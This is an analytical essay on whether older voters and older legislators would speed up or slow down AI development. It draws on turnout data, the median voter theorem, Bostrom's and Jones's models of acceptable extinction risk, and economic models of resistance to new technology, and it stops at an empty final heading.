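# Aging electorates, older officeholders and the speed of AI development

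## Older voters, older officeholders and the decisions that set AI's pace

The populations and electorates of rich democracies are aging, and governments have begun to make decisions that speed up or slow down artificial intelligence. These trends raise the question of whether an older electorate or legislature would choose a different AI pace than a younger one. AI pace means how fast companies develop and deploy more capable AI, as far as policy can change it.

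Commentators often call rule by the old "gerontocracy." The word covers two situations that can occur separately. A country can have old officeholders, and it can have an old electorate that gets its way whatever the officeholders' ages.

### How old voters and officeholders are

The United States has a fairly young population for a rich country. Its median age is about 39, according to Census Bureau data in the University of Virginia's *Why Are US Politicians So Old?* The median is close to 50 in Japan, in the mid-forties in Germany and about 40 in the United Kingdom, according to United Nations estimates. Children, who do not vote, lower all these medians. The New York Times opinion essay *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* gives estimates by Phil Keisling, a former Oregon secretary of state, of the median ages of Americans who can vote and of those who do. The table compares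 his estimates with the ages of members of Congress from Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025).

| Group in the United States | Median age | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 39 | University of Virginia |
| Eligible voters | 48 | The New York Times |
| People who vote | 52 | The New York Times |
| Voters outside presidential contests | 55 or 56 | The New York Times |
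| Voters in primaries | 65 | The New York Times |
| House of Representatives, January 2025 | 57.5 | Pew Research Center |
| Senate, January 2025 | 64.7 | Pew Research Center |

The median representative is almost 19 years older than the median American, which is the comparison critics of Congress usually make. The gap is about ten years when the comparison is with eligible voters, and about two years with people who vote in midterms. The median senator is as old as the median primary voter. So a good part of the age gap between politicians and the public reflects how much older voters are than the population as a whole.

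Differences in turnout create that gap. In the 2024 presidential election, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24, according to the census data in USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025). The gap is wider in midterms. The political scientist David Hopkins, quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026), puts turnout in 2022 at 26% for eligible citizens under 30 and 64% for those over 60, about two and a half times as high. In the November 2026 midterms, 27% of people aged 18 to 29 voted, which was their second-highest midterm turnout in thirty years, as the youth-voting researcher Sara Suzuki reports in Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026).

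Turnout also rises with age in other countries. In Japan's 2021 general election, about 37% of people in their twenties voted, compared with about 71% of people in their sixties. The gap is smaller in Germany, where more than three quarters of eligible voters aged 21 to 29 took part in the 2021 election, according to *The Age Divide*, a report on age and electoral systems (Pocasangre and Wahl, 2025). But people aged 60 and over make up about four in ten eligible voters in Germany, so they would have a large share of the vote even if all age groups turned out at the same rate.

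Some of the American figures are less reliable than the table suggests, especially the median age of 65 for primary voters. Ages in primaries often come from voter files, and Marquette Law School found that in Wisconsin the voters whose ages are missing are overwhelmingly young, so counting only voters with known ages makes the electorate look older than it is. Primary voters do still skew old. AARP's *Voters 50+ Will Make Up as Much as 75% of Electorate* reports that voters aged 50 and over cast 72 to 74% of the ballots in recent congressional primaries in one Manhattan district, though AARP lobbies for older Americans and has an interest in the point. Sources also disagree about the general electorate. The Nation (2025) puts the average voter at 47, five years below Keisling's median. This may be only because means and medians differ and writers use "voter" loosely for people who are merely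 eligible.

Voters are especially likely to be older in local elections and in off-cycle elections, which are held outside the national calendar. The New York Times essay also mentions town meetings where residents fight over land use, discussed below. Campaign money also comes disproportionately from older people. Political scientists Adam Bonica and Jacob Grumbach weighted donors by the size of their gifts and found that the average dollar came from a 64-year-old, according to The Nation's summary of their work. Donors aged 40 or younger gave 9% of the total.

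President Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026. In August 2026 the average senator was about 64 and the average representative about 58, and a quarter of Congress was over 70, according to Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026). Pew Research Center found that the Senate's median age rose from 62.4 in 2017 to 65.3 in 2023 and then slipped, while the House was younger in 2025 than in 2017, so the common claim that Congress is older than ever is slightly out of date. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) counts the members who will be gone in January 2027. Even so, because the remaining senators keep getting older, the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the last one was at its start, according to a New York Times calculation in Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026).

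Old legislators are common worldwide. Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner (2024) note in *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics* that only 17.5% of national parliamentarians were under 40 in 2021, when half the world's people were under 30. The United States is still an outlier among rich countries. Pocasangre and Wahl find that it has the widest age gap between legislators and population in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the highest share of representatives over 60, although its population is not among the oldest in the group. Japan has older voters, while the United States stands out for the age of its politicians, and this difference helps researchers study which of the two matters for policy.

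Pocasangre and Wahl blame the high age of Congress on a shortage of young candidates, which they trace to winner-take-all elections, and they play down the role of incumbents who stay in office. They compare Congress with the whole population, which favors that explanation. Representatives who first won a seat in 2024 had a median age of 50.2, according to Pew Research Center, which is far above the population's median but only about two years above that of eligible voters. The median for the whole House is about seven years higher than for these newcomers, and that gap seems to come from tenure. James Curry, a political scientist at Notre Dame, told Roll Call that seniority rules reward members for staying, and that voters who say they dislike old politicians tend to re-elect them anyway.

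### The median voter

An old electorate changes policy only if votes affect policy, and the median voter result is the simplest account of how they do. The economist Duncan Black set it out for committees in 1948, and Anthony Downs applied it to party competition in 1957.

Suppose five people must decide how many months a company should wait between finishing a powerful AI model and releasing it. Their favorite answers are 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24. If they vote between 6 and 12, the people who favor 0, 3 and 6 choose 6, which wins three to two. If they vote between 6 and 3, 6 wins again with the votes of those who favor 6, 12 and 24. No other number can beat 6, because the median voter, who favors it, would join those who want a shorter wait to defeat anything longer, and those who want a longer wait to defeat anything shorter.

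The result needs several conditions:

- The options lie along a single line, such as months of delay.
- Each voter has one favorite point and likes options less the farther they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.
- People vote for the option they prefer, two options at a time, and the majority wins. The median that counts is the median among those who turn up.
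- When people elect candidates instead of choosing policies, there are two candidates, both want above all to win, both know roughly where voters stand, and the winner does what he or she promised.

AI policy fits poorly with nearly all of these assumptions. A voter might prefer a worldwide halt, then an all-out race with China, and rank a slow middle course last, which gives that voter's preferences two peaks. Elections also combine many issues. The economy was the top issue in the 2026 midterms, and young voters ranked health care and the war in Iran next, according to Fortune. A candidate could win that election with a position on AI far from the median voter's.

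There is a further trap, which is to confuse the median voter with the voter of median age. Write a person's preferred wait as

*w = α + β × age + everything else*

where β is the number of extra months of delay that goes with each extra year of age. If "everything else" has nothing to do with age and scatters evenly around zero, then an electorate that is older across the board by Δ years has a median preferred wait that is longer by about β × Δ. Take the seven or eight years between eligible Americans and those who vote outside presidential contests. With an invented β of half a month, low youth turnout would add almost four months to the wait. With a β of zero the electorate could age by decades and the median would stay put, and with a negative β an aging electorate would want AI sooner. Nearly everything in dispute about age and AI comes down to the sign and size of β.

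### Remaining years, and growing older versus being born earlier

One reason to expect β to differ from zero is that older people have fewer years left to live. Economists study this with overlapping-generations models. In the simplest version, everyone lives for two periods, working in the first and living on savings or a pension in the second. A new generation arrives each period, so workers and retirees always share one economy. In political versions, they also vote on the same taxes.

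The logic fits in one line. Let a policy cost each person *c* today and pay *b* a year, starting *d* years from now. Someone with *R* remaining years gains on balance only if

*R > d + c/b*

A policy that costs $1,000 and pays $100 a year from the fifth year onward is worthwhile for anyone who expects to live more than 15 years. A 45-year-old American can expect to live roughly 35 more years and should vote for it, while an 80-year-old can expect about nine and should vote against it.

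The inequality oversimplifies the motives of an 80-year-old, for example by leaving out grandchildren. Baskaran and colleagues list several reasons why older politicians might still look after the young. One is altruism, and another comes from a model by the economist Panu Poutvaara in which educating the young raises the value of land that the old own. The inequality also treats *R* as fixed, but the result can be quite different if the policy itself might lengthen lives.

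Even a clear gap between old and young in a poll could have more than one cause. An age effect is a change in people's views as they grow older. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A period effect is a change across all ages at once, such as a war or a pandemic might cause. A single poll cannot separate age effects from cohort effects, yet the two lead to very different forecasts. Views particular to an older cohort will disappear as its members die, while views that come with age will persist because each generation adopts them as it grows old.

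### How governments change AI's pace

Voters almost never get a ballot on AI pace as such. They choose people, who then make decisions of roughly these kinds:

- Licensing. A government can forbid companies to train or release models above some level of capability without a permit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an agency of this sort to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023.
- Mandatory testing before or after release. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. How much this slows anyone depends on how long the tests take and on what follows a bad result.
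- Pauses, meaning a halt to some kind of training or deployment for a set time or until developers meet a condition. An open letter of March 2023 asked for six months.
- Limits on computing power. These can cap the size of a training run or restrict who may buy advanced chips. Washington has limited chip exports to China since October 2022, a measure that aims to slow one country and leave another free to run.
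- Data-center permits: zoning, water, and connections to the power grid. Texas elected a governor in November 2026 who had vowed a freeze on data centers, as Fortune reported.
- Subsidies, which push the other way. They include tax breaks, research grants and public money for chip factories, such as the roughly $52 billion in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.
- Federal limits on state rules, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can bar the states from regulating AI and so remove brakes that a state has applied or might apply. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing such state rules from a budget bill. With a margin like that, the senators' ages can have had little to do with the outcome.

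Different electorates influence different decisions on this list. The president and federal agencies make most decisions about export controls, and individual voters have little direct influence over them. A data center often needs approval from a county board or town council, and the people who elect these bodies and attend their hearings make up some of the oldest electorates in the country. If age does shape opinion on AI, it may affect decisions about data center sites well before it affects the rules for training runs.

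There are three views on how an aging electorate would affect the pace of AI development. One is that older people will want AI sooner, because they have fewer years left to wait for the medical progress it might bring. Another is that older electorates will slow AI down, because they would live through the upheaval and danger but might not live long enough to benefit. The third is that age is a poor predictor of people's views on AI, because those views differ far more among people of the same age than between the average old person and the average young one.

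## The case that older people will want AI sooner

If advanced AI brings large medical advances, the people closest to death have the most reason to want it soon. This is the simplest argument for a negative β, meaning that an older electorate would prefer a shorter wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), develops it in the most detail. Bostrom spent much of his career warning that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. He still takes that risk seriously, but now argues that a good deal of it may be worth taking from the standpoint of people alive today, and that the old have more reason to hurry than the young.

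### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might live several more months without an operation, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The patient is much more likely to die during the operation, but one who survives may have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades anyway. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people can survive that game by not playing.

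The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *L0* be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L1* the number if it arrives and goes well. Launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × *L1*, which is more than *L0* when

*x < 1 − L0/L1*

Bostrom sets *L0* at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He sets *L1* at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. These values give a threshold of 97%. If medicine raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

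These thresholds are examples of acceptable risk, the highest probability of an AI catastrophe at which a person still expects to gain from going ahead. With 1,400 years at stake, acceptable risk hardly depends on age: it is 96% for someone with 50 remaining years and 99% for someone with 10. The gap is wider if success adds only 20 years to each life. Acceptable risk is then 29% for the younger person and 67% for the older one, because 20 more years would triple the older person's remaining life but lengthen the younger person's by only 40%.

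Bostrom also counts improvements in health, but these may matter less to old people than one would guess. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He infers from this that very old people value their lives highly, which seems right. But someone who would trade at most one month in twelve for excellent health should also accept at most about an 8% risk of death for it. Any further risk they would accept has to be for the extra years of life.

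Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the launch date that best serves people who are old, sick or poor is earlier than the one that best serves people who are comfortable and secure. In a footnote he adds that what people say they want may differ, because they may have other beliefs about the risk or care about a grandchild or generations not yet born. So his argument predicts how older people will vote only if they see their interests the way he does.

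### How long each age would wait

Governments have more options than launching now or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting improves the odds, but some people die during the wait. Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens at a given date, and *S* the probability that a particular person is still alive then. When the years after a successful launch far outnumber the years before it, that person does best by choosing the date with the highest value of

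*S × (1 − P)*

which is the chance of both living to see the launch and surviving it. Another year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by the proportion −*P*′/(1 − *P*), where *P*′ is the yearly change in the risk, a negative number while the risk is falling. The same year lowers the chance of being there by the person's own death rate, *m*. So it is worth waiting as long as

*−P′/(1 − P) > m*

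This simplifies Bostrom's model, which also counts the years people live before the launch. His model gives everyone the same death rate, but real death rates vary greatly with age. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man has a 0.21% chance of dying in the year after turning 30, and a woman 0.09%. At 80 the figures are 5.6% and 4.1%. Averaged across men and women, the death rate at 80 is about 33 times the rate at 30.

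Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its level every year. A year's delay would cut it to 18% and raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That gain is smaller than the 80-year-old's annual death rate of 4.8%, so he or she should want to launch now, but larger than the 30-year-old's 0.15%, so the younger person should wait. The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and the younger person's death rate climbs with age. The two become equal after about 18 years, when the risk is down to 3%.

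The table gives the preferred wait at several ages, starting from a 20% risk, for three speeds of safety progress.

| Age now | Years of waiting if the risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 44 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 52 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 65 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own models, because there is little point in waiting when progress is very slow and the wait is soon over when it is very fast. The difference between younger and older people's waits is also largest at a moderate speed. When the risk halves every year, the 30-year-old's wait and the 80-year-old's differ by only four years.

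Bostrom favors moving quickly to a fully capable system and then pausing for a few months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have such a system, because they can then study it directly instead of guessing. If he is right about the speed of progress at that stage, this kind of pause should divide old and young only a little, and much less than a moratorium of ten or twenty years would.

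The middle column also gives a value for β. An electorate whose median age rises from 44 to 52 would want to wait nine years instead of twelve, which is about four and a half months less for every extra year of age. Preferred waits fall steadily with age here, so the voter of median age also has the median preference. But β depends heavily on the speed of safety research, which nobody knows. Between the same two ages, the difference is only a month or two per year of age if the risk halves every year, and zero if the risk falls by 1% a year. The calculation also assumes an enormous reward. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the years before the launch would count for more and everyone would want to wait longer.

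Bostrom describes how voters could put off a launch forever. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades. By then, a new group of similar age has taken over and may have its own reasons for delay. An older electorate would be less prone to this. Endless delay also becomes less likely as the risk of launching falls, because each new group has less to gain from waiting.

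### Life extension reverses the order

All of this depends on AI lengthening lives. If it only makes people richer, the young have more reason than the old to want it sooner, because they have more time to enjoy the money.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. For this he needed to compare years of life with income. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If people's well-being rises with the logarithm of what they consume, so that every doubling adds the same amount, then a year is worth

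*6 + ln(c)*

where *c* is consumption relative to today.

Jones compares growth of 2% a year without AI with 10% a year if AI goes well. If well-being rises roughly logarithmically as people get richer, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 35% for the faster growth. If well-being instead levels off toward a ceiling, another common assumption, the acceptable risk falls to about 5%, and even infinite wealth would raise it to only about 7%. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 57% in the near-logarithmic case and 29% in the case with a ceiling. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units," so longer lives do not lose their value the way extra money does.

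Jones has a single planner decide for everyone, so age plays no part in his results. But his numbers can also illustrate the choice facing people of different ages. Take someone with *R* remaining years who gives future years the same weight as present ones. Adding up the value of each year gives

*6R + 0.01R²* without AI, and *6R + 0.05R²* with it.

For someone with 50 years left to live, about the average at age 30, these come to 325 and 425, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/425, or 24%. For someone with 10 years left, about the average at 79, they come to 61 and 65, and the acceptable risk is 6%. Without life extension, then, the younger person should accept about four times as much risk as the older one.

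If successful AI adds 20 years to both lives, the values with AI rise to 665 for the younger person and 225 for the older one. Acceptable risk becomes 51% for the younger person and 73% for the older one, so the order reverses. The next table repeats the calculation with a 3% yearly discount on future well-being and a ceiling on well-being (each year is worth 7 − 1/*c*).

| Assumption | 50 years left | 10 years left | 50 years left, plus 20 | 10 years left, plus 20 |
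|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, no discounting | 24% | 6% | 51% | 73% |
| Logarithmic, 3% discounting | 19% | 6% | 32% | 63% |
| Ceiling on well-being, no discounting | 6% | 4% | 34% | 70% |

The reversal holds under both changes. Discounting even widens the gap, because the younger person's extra years are half a century away. Reversing the order takes only about three added years of life in the logarithmic case and a few months in the case with a ceiling.

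The older person has to live long enough to get the treatment. If the chance of that were 37%, and the younger person were sure to get it, both would accept the same 51% risk. About 42% of American 80-year-olds live another ten years, so the reversal can hold if the treatments arrive roughly ten years after the launch, but not twenty. Bostrom points out that new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He says this about AI that falls just short of superintelligence, but trials could also slow a superintelligence's medicines, unless regulators changed the rules or the AI found reliable substitutes for testing on people.

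If the median voter's age rose from about 44 to 52, their remaining years would fall from 37 to 30. The acceptable risk would fall from 19% to 16% without life extension, but rise from 53% to 56% with 20 added years of life. Both changes are small compared with the disagreement among experts about how large the risk is. Eight years of aging would barely affect whether the median voter takes the gamble, though it could make them want to take it sooner.

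Other economists are more cautious than the logarithmic version suggests. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the extinction risk cannot be brought to zero. They overturn this result only by assuming that well-being has no ceiling. But they consider how much risk humanity as a whole should take for economic growth, whereas an 80-year-old might weigh that risk against the chance of 20 more years of life.

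### Who would live to see it

The two people in these examples face a launch today, but the technology may take years to arrive, and older people may die before it does. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous writer born in 2001, tries to estimate the chances for people of different ages. It combines American death rates with a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, will most likely arrive around 2034. It also uses the writer's own fairly pessimistic estimate of the risk from AGI, and assumes an 80% chance that humanity, if it survives, will eventually cure aging, with an average wait of five years for the cure.

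For someone born in 2001, the simulation gave these results:

- a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives
- a 35% chance of dying because of AGI
- a 12% chance of surviving AGI but dying without a cure for aging, almost always because no cure ever comes
- a 43% chance of living to see aging cured

Someone born in 1990 had about a 40% chance of living to see a cure for aging. For everyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were death from AGI and a cure for aging. The earlier people were born, the more likely they were to die before AGI arrived. The writer also ran the simulation with AGI arriving later, around 2056, and a risk that starts at 15% and falls to 1% by 2060. On those assumptions, the chance of death from AGI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people, and dying before AGI became one of the two most common outcomes.

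These are one person's guesses, and the five-year wait for a cure is the weakest. A reader of the essay objected that efforts to slow aging have achieved very little so far, and that experiments on aging take a long time because the subjects have to age. The AGI forecast has held up better. In April 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032, according to Growiec and Prettner.

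The life table shows that an earlier cure for aging would raise an 80-year-old's chance of living to see it much more than a younger adult's. Suppose AGI arrives in six years, goes well, and cures aging five years after that. An 80-year-old American has about a 36% chance of living to see the cure. If policy could bring it forward by three years, that chance would rise to 55%. For a 52-year-old, the median age of Americans who vote, it would rise from 92% to 95%, and for a 30-year-old from about 98% to 99%.

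So the self-interested case for acceleration is strong for people around 80 and weak for the median voter, who will probably live to see AGI whether or not anyone hurries. A small increase in the risk of catastrophe would cancel a three-point gain. The essay's writer likewise argues against acceleration, because it saves some people who would have died before AI arrived but kills some who would have survived a more careful launch. The writer thinks working on AI safety, or just living healthily, is a better choice even for the vast majority of purely selfish people.

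### Jobs and shares

Older people also have financial reasons to favor fast AI, and these do not depend on a cure for aging. Retired people have no job for AI to take. In *We're living in the 'G-shaped economy'*, Ma (2026) reports Wall Street analyst Ed Yardeni's argument that baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, are largely insulated from a labor market that AI could disrupt. They are retired or close to it, so their spending does not depend much on wages or hiring.

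Older Americans also own much of the stock market. Boomers hold about 54% of the stocks and mutual funds that American households own, worth close to $30 trillion, by Yardeni's figures. According to the data-graphics site Voronoi, Americans aged 70 and over held 38.9% of household stocks and funds in mid-2025, up from 18.9% in 1990. Households headed by someone 70 or over owned almost twice as much as all households headed by someone under 55, although the younger group had owned more until 2014.

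The AI boom has added to this wealth. Americans aged 55 and over hold about $140 trillion, roughly three quarters of the country's net worth. Their wealth grew by more than 20% in two years, and *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of that growth to a stock rally fueled by AI. A Federal Reserve survey found that families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families became poorer over the past three years (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026). The oldest group's net worth rose by 37% over that period, far more than any other group's (CBS News, *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.*).

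Older people have a more immediate interest in the pace of AI through share prices than through medicine. They don't have to live until 2040 to benefit from a rise in the stock market, and a law that slowed AI companies could reduce the value of a retirement account within days. For share prices, *d* is close to zero in the previous section's inequality, *R > d + c/b*.

But this argument has limits. Ma also cites a Visa report that found housing costs and debts leave many boomers with much less money to spare than the totals suggest. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a reversal of the AI rally would be painful, especially for people who own a lot of stock. A weak job market would affect retired people too, since many of them would end up helping adult children who could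 not find work, as Yardeni also notes.

Money is also a poor reason to accept a risk of death. In the logarithmic example, a person with 10 remaining years and no life extension accepts a 6% risk. If successful AI also doubled that person's consumption overnight, the acceptable risk would rise only to 15%, compared with 73% for 20 more years of life. So owning shares may give older people a reason to oppose taxes on data centers or expensive rules for AI companies, where the main stakes are economic, but it gives them much less reason to risk a catastrophe.

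Wealth may even make older people more cautious. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards, and the old are now the richest age group in the United States. Bostrom groups the old and the poor as people with reason to hurry, but in America the two groups overlap less and less. But the effect of wealth is tiny when people also stand to live much longer. In the example with 20 added years, someone with twice the average consumption accepts a 72% risk instead of 73%.

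### Objections to the self-interested case

Bostrom's paper drew a lot of criticism online, much of it about ethics. One critic pointed out that in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal horrifying. A footnote in the paper does allow for reading the risk as the share of people who die. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. This seems a fair defense of the paper, but voters who are horrified by the deal are unlikely to use the rule when they choose a candidate.

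Other critics objected to the focus on people alive today. They argued that existing people care whether humanity continues after them, so their interests extend beyond their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective and did not consider it the whole truth. He also argued that governments and voters give little weight to people who might live in the far future, and spend much more on comforts for the current population. He is probably right about government budgets. But people can neglect the distant future and still strongly oppose human extinction, and the self-interested model treats extinction as no worse for a person than an ordinary death.

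One objection that bears more directly on older people is that AI could bring about something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it, which the models leave out. An 80-year-old has few years to lose, but if AI could keep them alive for centuries, they could also suffer for centuries, so they may have more to lose than the models imply.

Critics also argued that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. They mentioned research on aging, and cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a slower pace better for people alive today. In one example in his paper, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer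 launch. Older people who believe in this alternative could want faster medical AI and slower general AI, and voters may well prefer that combination to either a race or a pause.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of choosing a narrow framework that favors speed and then using its narrowness as an excuse, since Bostrom can always say that the recommendations belong to the framework and not to him. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. Häggström guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

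Häggström is 58. An American man of that age has about 23 years left, so by Bostrom's simple rule he should accept a risk of up to 98%. But he finds acceleration abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His opinion is weak evidence of what others his age think, and his guess about ordinary people isn't based on a survey. Still, he rejects the gamble even though he understands the arithmetic, which most older voters have never seen.

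## The case that older electorates will hold AI back

Economists have tried for decades to explain why countries turn down technology that would make them richer. In several models from the late 1990s and 2000s, age is part of the explanation. A new technology often brings costs early and benefits late, so older people may bear the costs without living or working long enough to benefit. If AI is like the technologies in these models, an aging electorate will want to wait longer before adopting it.

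### Reforms as investments

*Voting on majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2004) compares political reforms to investments, because people pay for them first and benefit later. In its model, a reform that costs each voter 10 today and returns 1 a year afterwards benefits only those who expect to live more than ten more years. The paper adds that older people may also oppose reforms because they are richer and pay more of the taxes that fund them.

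At American death rates, the cutoff age for favoring this reform is about 79, so a large majority of voters would support it. The median American voter is 52, has about 30 years left to live, and should support anything that pays for itself in that time. Short remaining lifespans would therefore block only very slow or very expensive projects. The cutoff is younger if the benefits come as higher wages. A 52-year-old who plans to retire at 65 has 13 working years left and would lose from a reform that takes 15 years of higher wages to recover its cost.

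Age can also affect the voting rules. Messner and Polborn show that if people vote on how large a majority future reforms should need, they choose more than half. As a simplified example, suppose voters' ages run evenly from 20 to 80, everyone lives to 80, and support for reform falls with age. Under simple majority rule, 50-year-olds cast the deciding vote. But someone who is 50 today will be 65 on average over the rest of their life, and would rather have 65-year-olds decide. Requiring 75% support gives 65-year-olds the deciding vote, because three quarters of voters are younger than that. The threshold voters want rises with their age, so the 50-year-olds' choice wins.

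### Older workers and the cost of learning

New technology can also take time and effort to learn. *Vested Interests and Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Canton, de Groot and Nahuis, 1999) models a technology that raises workers' real incomes by making goods cheaper, but that workers have to learn how to use. Age groups vote on whether to adopt it, and the majority decides. Workers oppose it if the effort of learning it outweighs the benefit of lower prices. Those near the end of their careers are the most likely to lose, because they have the least time left to benefit. If the groups that lose have a majority, they block the technology and the economy grows more slowly. The journal version, *Vested interest and resistance to technology adoption* (2002), predicts a link between a country's age mix and its growth.

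Canton and his co-authors find that tougher competition between companies can weaken the resistance, provided people are fairly willing to give up leisure for more consumption. Competition passes more of the technology's gains on to workers. By this logic, voters should be friendlier to AI if AI companies are in a price war than if one company has a monopoly.

The same reasoning implies that retirees should support the technology older workers oppose, because retirees buy the cheaper goods but have no job to relearn. Suppose 35% of voters are younger workers who would gain, 40% are older workers who would lose, and 25% are retirees. Without the retirees, the older workers win and block the technology. If the retirees vote in their own interest, it passes by 60 to 40. So resistance should grow as people approach retirement and drop once they retire. The median American voter is at an age when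 resistance should be growing. If the median voter were 15 years older, they would probably be retired and have much less to lose.

AI may also take less learning than earlier technologies, since people can use a chatbot by typing ordinary sentences. Erik Canton, who helped build the model and is now an economist at the European Commission, thinks this underestimates the work for companies, which often have to retrain staff, reassign tasks and sometimes reorganize. He makes this argument in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), an article on why Dutch firms are slow to adopt AI. He combines a survey of almost 15,000 firms, most of them European, with an index of how strictly each country regulates collective dismissals. For each one-unit increase in the index, a firm is 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI. The differences between countries are largest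 among big firms, which have the most existing jobs to rearrange.

Dismissal rules have almost no relationship with the use of cloud computing, which firms can add without reorganizing much. Canton takes this as a sign that the rules matter when a technology requires firms to reorganize. But his results also show that strict rules go with less use of digital security tools, and the difference is about as large as for AI. Security software doesn't usually require a company to redesign jobs, so something else about these countries may be part of the explanation. The study doesn't look at age, but it does suggest that voters could slow the spread of AI by protecting existing jobs, even if they never vote on AI itself.

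The learning-cost model doesn't account for AI replacing workers altogether. A 58-year-old who loses a job to AI may never find another at the same pay, however willing they are to learn. Large-scale replacement would therefore give older workers a stronger reason to resist AI than having to learn new skills would, though retirees would still lose little directly.

### Lobbying for a familiar technology

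Governments often control technology through product standards, permits and trade rules, where organized groups can matter more than voters. *Special Interests and Technological Change* (Bellettini and Ottaviano, 1999) therefore studies lobbying. In its model, people live for two periods, and society can keep its current technology or switch to a newer one. The newer one is better once people have learned to use it, which takes a period. It also starts off better if people had first mastered the old one, because some of their experience carries over.

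In an example with invented numbers, a technology that society adopted last period now produces 100 per person because people have learned to use it. The next version will produce 150 once they have mastered it.

| Choice | Output per person now | Output per person next period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the technology now, switch next period | 100 | 105 |
| Switch now, switch again next period | 90 | 135 |

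The old will be dead next period, so switching technologies now only costs them 10. The young also lose 10 now but gain 30 next period. If they value next period's income at 60% of today's, that gain is worth 18 to them, for a net gain of 8. Each group is willing to spend up to what it stands to gain or lose, and the regulator, who has no preference between the technologies, sides with whichever group offers more. If the groups are the same size, the old outbid the young by 10 to 8 and society keeps its existing technology.

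In the next period, both groups want to switch, because the new version now produces 105 from the start. So society switches every second period, and output grows about 22% per period on average. If the young always won, society would switch every period and output would grow 50% per period.

In general, the young win when

*(1 + n) × (v × G − L) > L*

where *n* is population growth from one generation to the next, *v* is the value of next period's income relative to today's, *G* is the gain next period and *L* is the loss today. With the numbers above, the young have to outnumber the old by more than 25%. If a generation is 30 years, that takes population growth of about 0.75% a year. Birth rates in most rich countries are too low to sustain even a constant population, so their younger generations will have less weight in this contest. An aging population therefore makes the stop-and-go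 pattern, and slower growth, more likely.

Bellettini and Ottaviano find that the lobbying produces the best result for the people alive at the time. It can still be bad for later generations, who would have inherited better technology but cannot lobby.

Both generations in the model can raise as much money as their interests justify. Since older Americans give a disproportionate share of campaign money, they probably have a larger advantage than they have in the model. But the model leaves out AI companies, which have much more at stake in a rule on AI than most individual donors of any age and can lobby for themselves.

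### Longer lives and lost majorities

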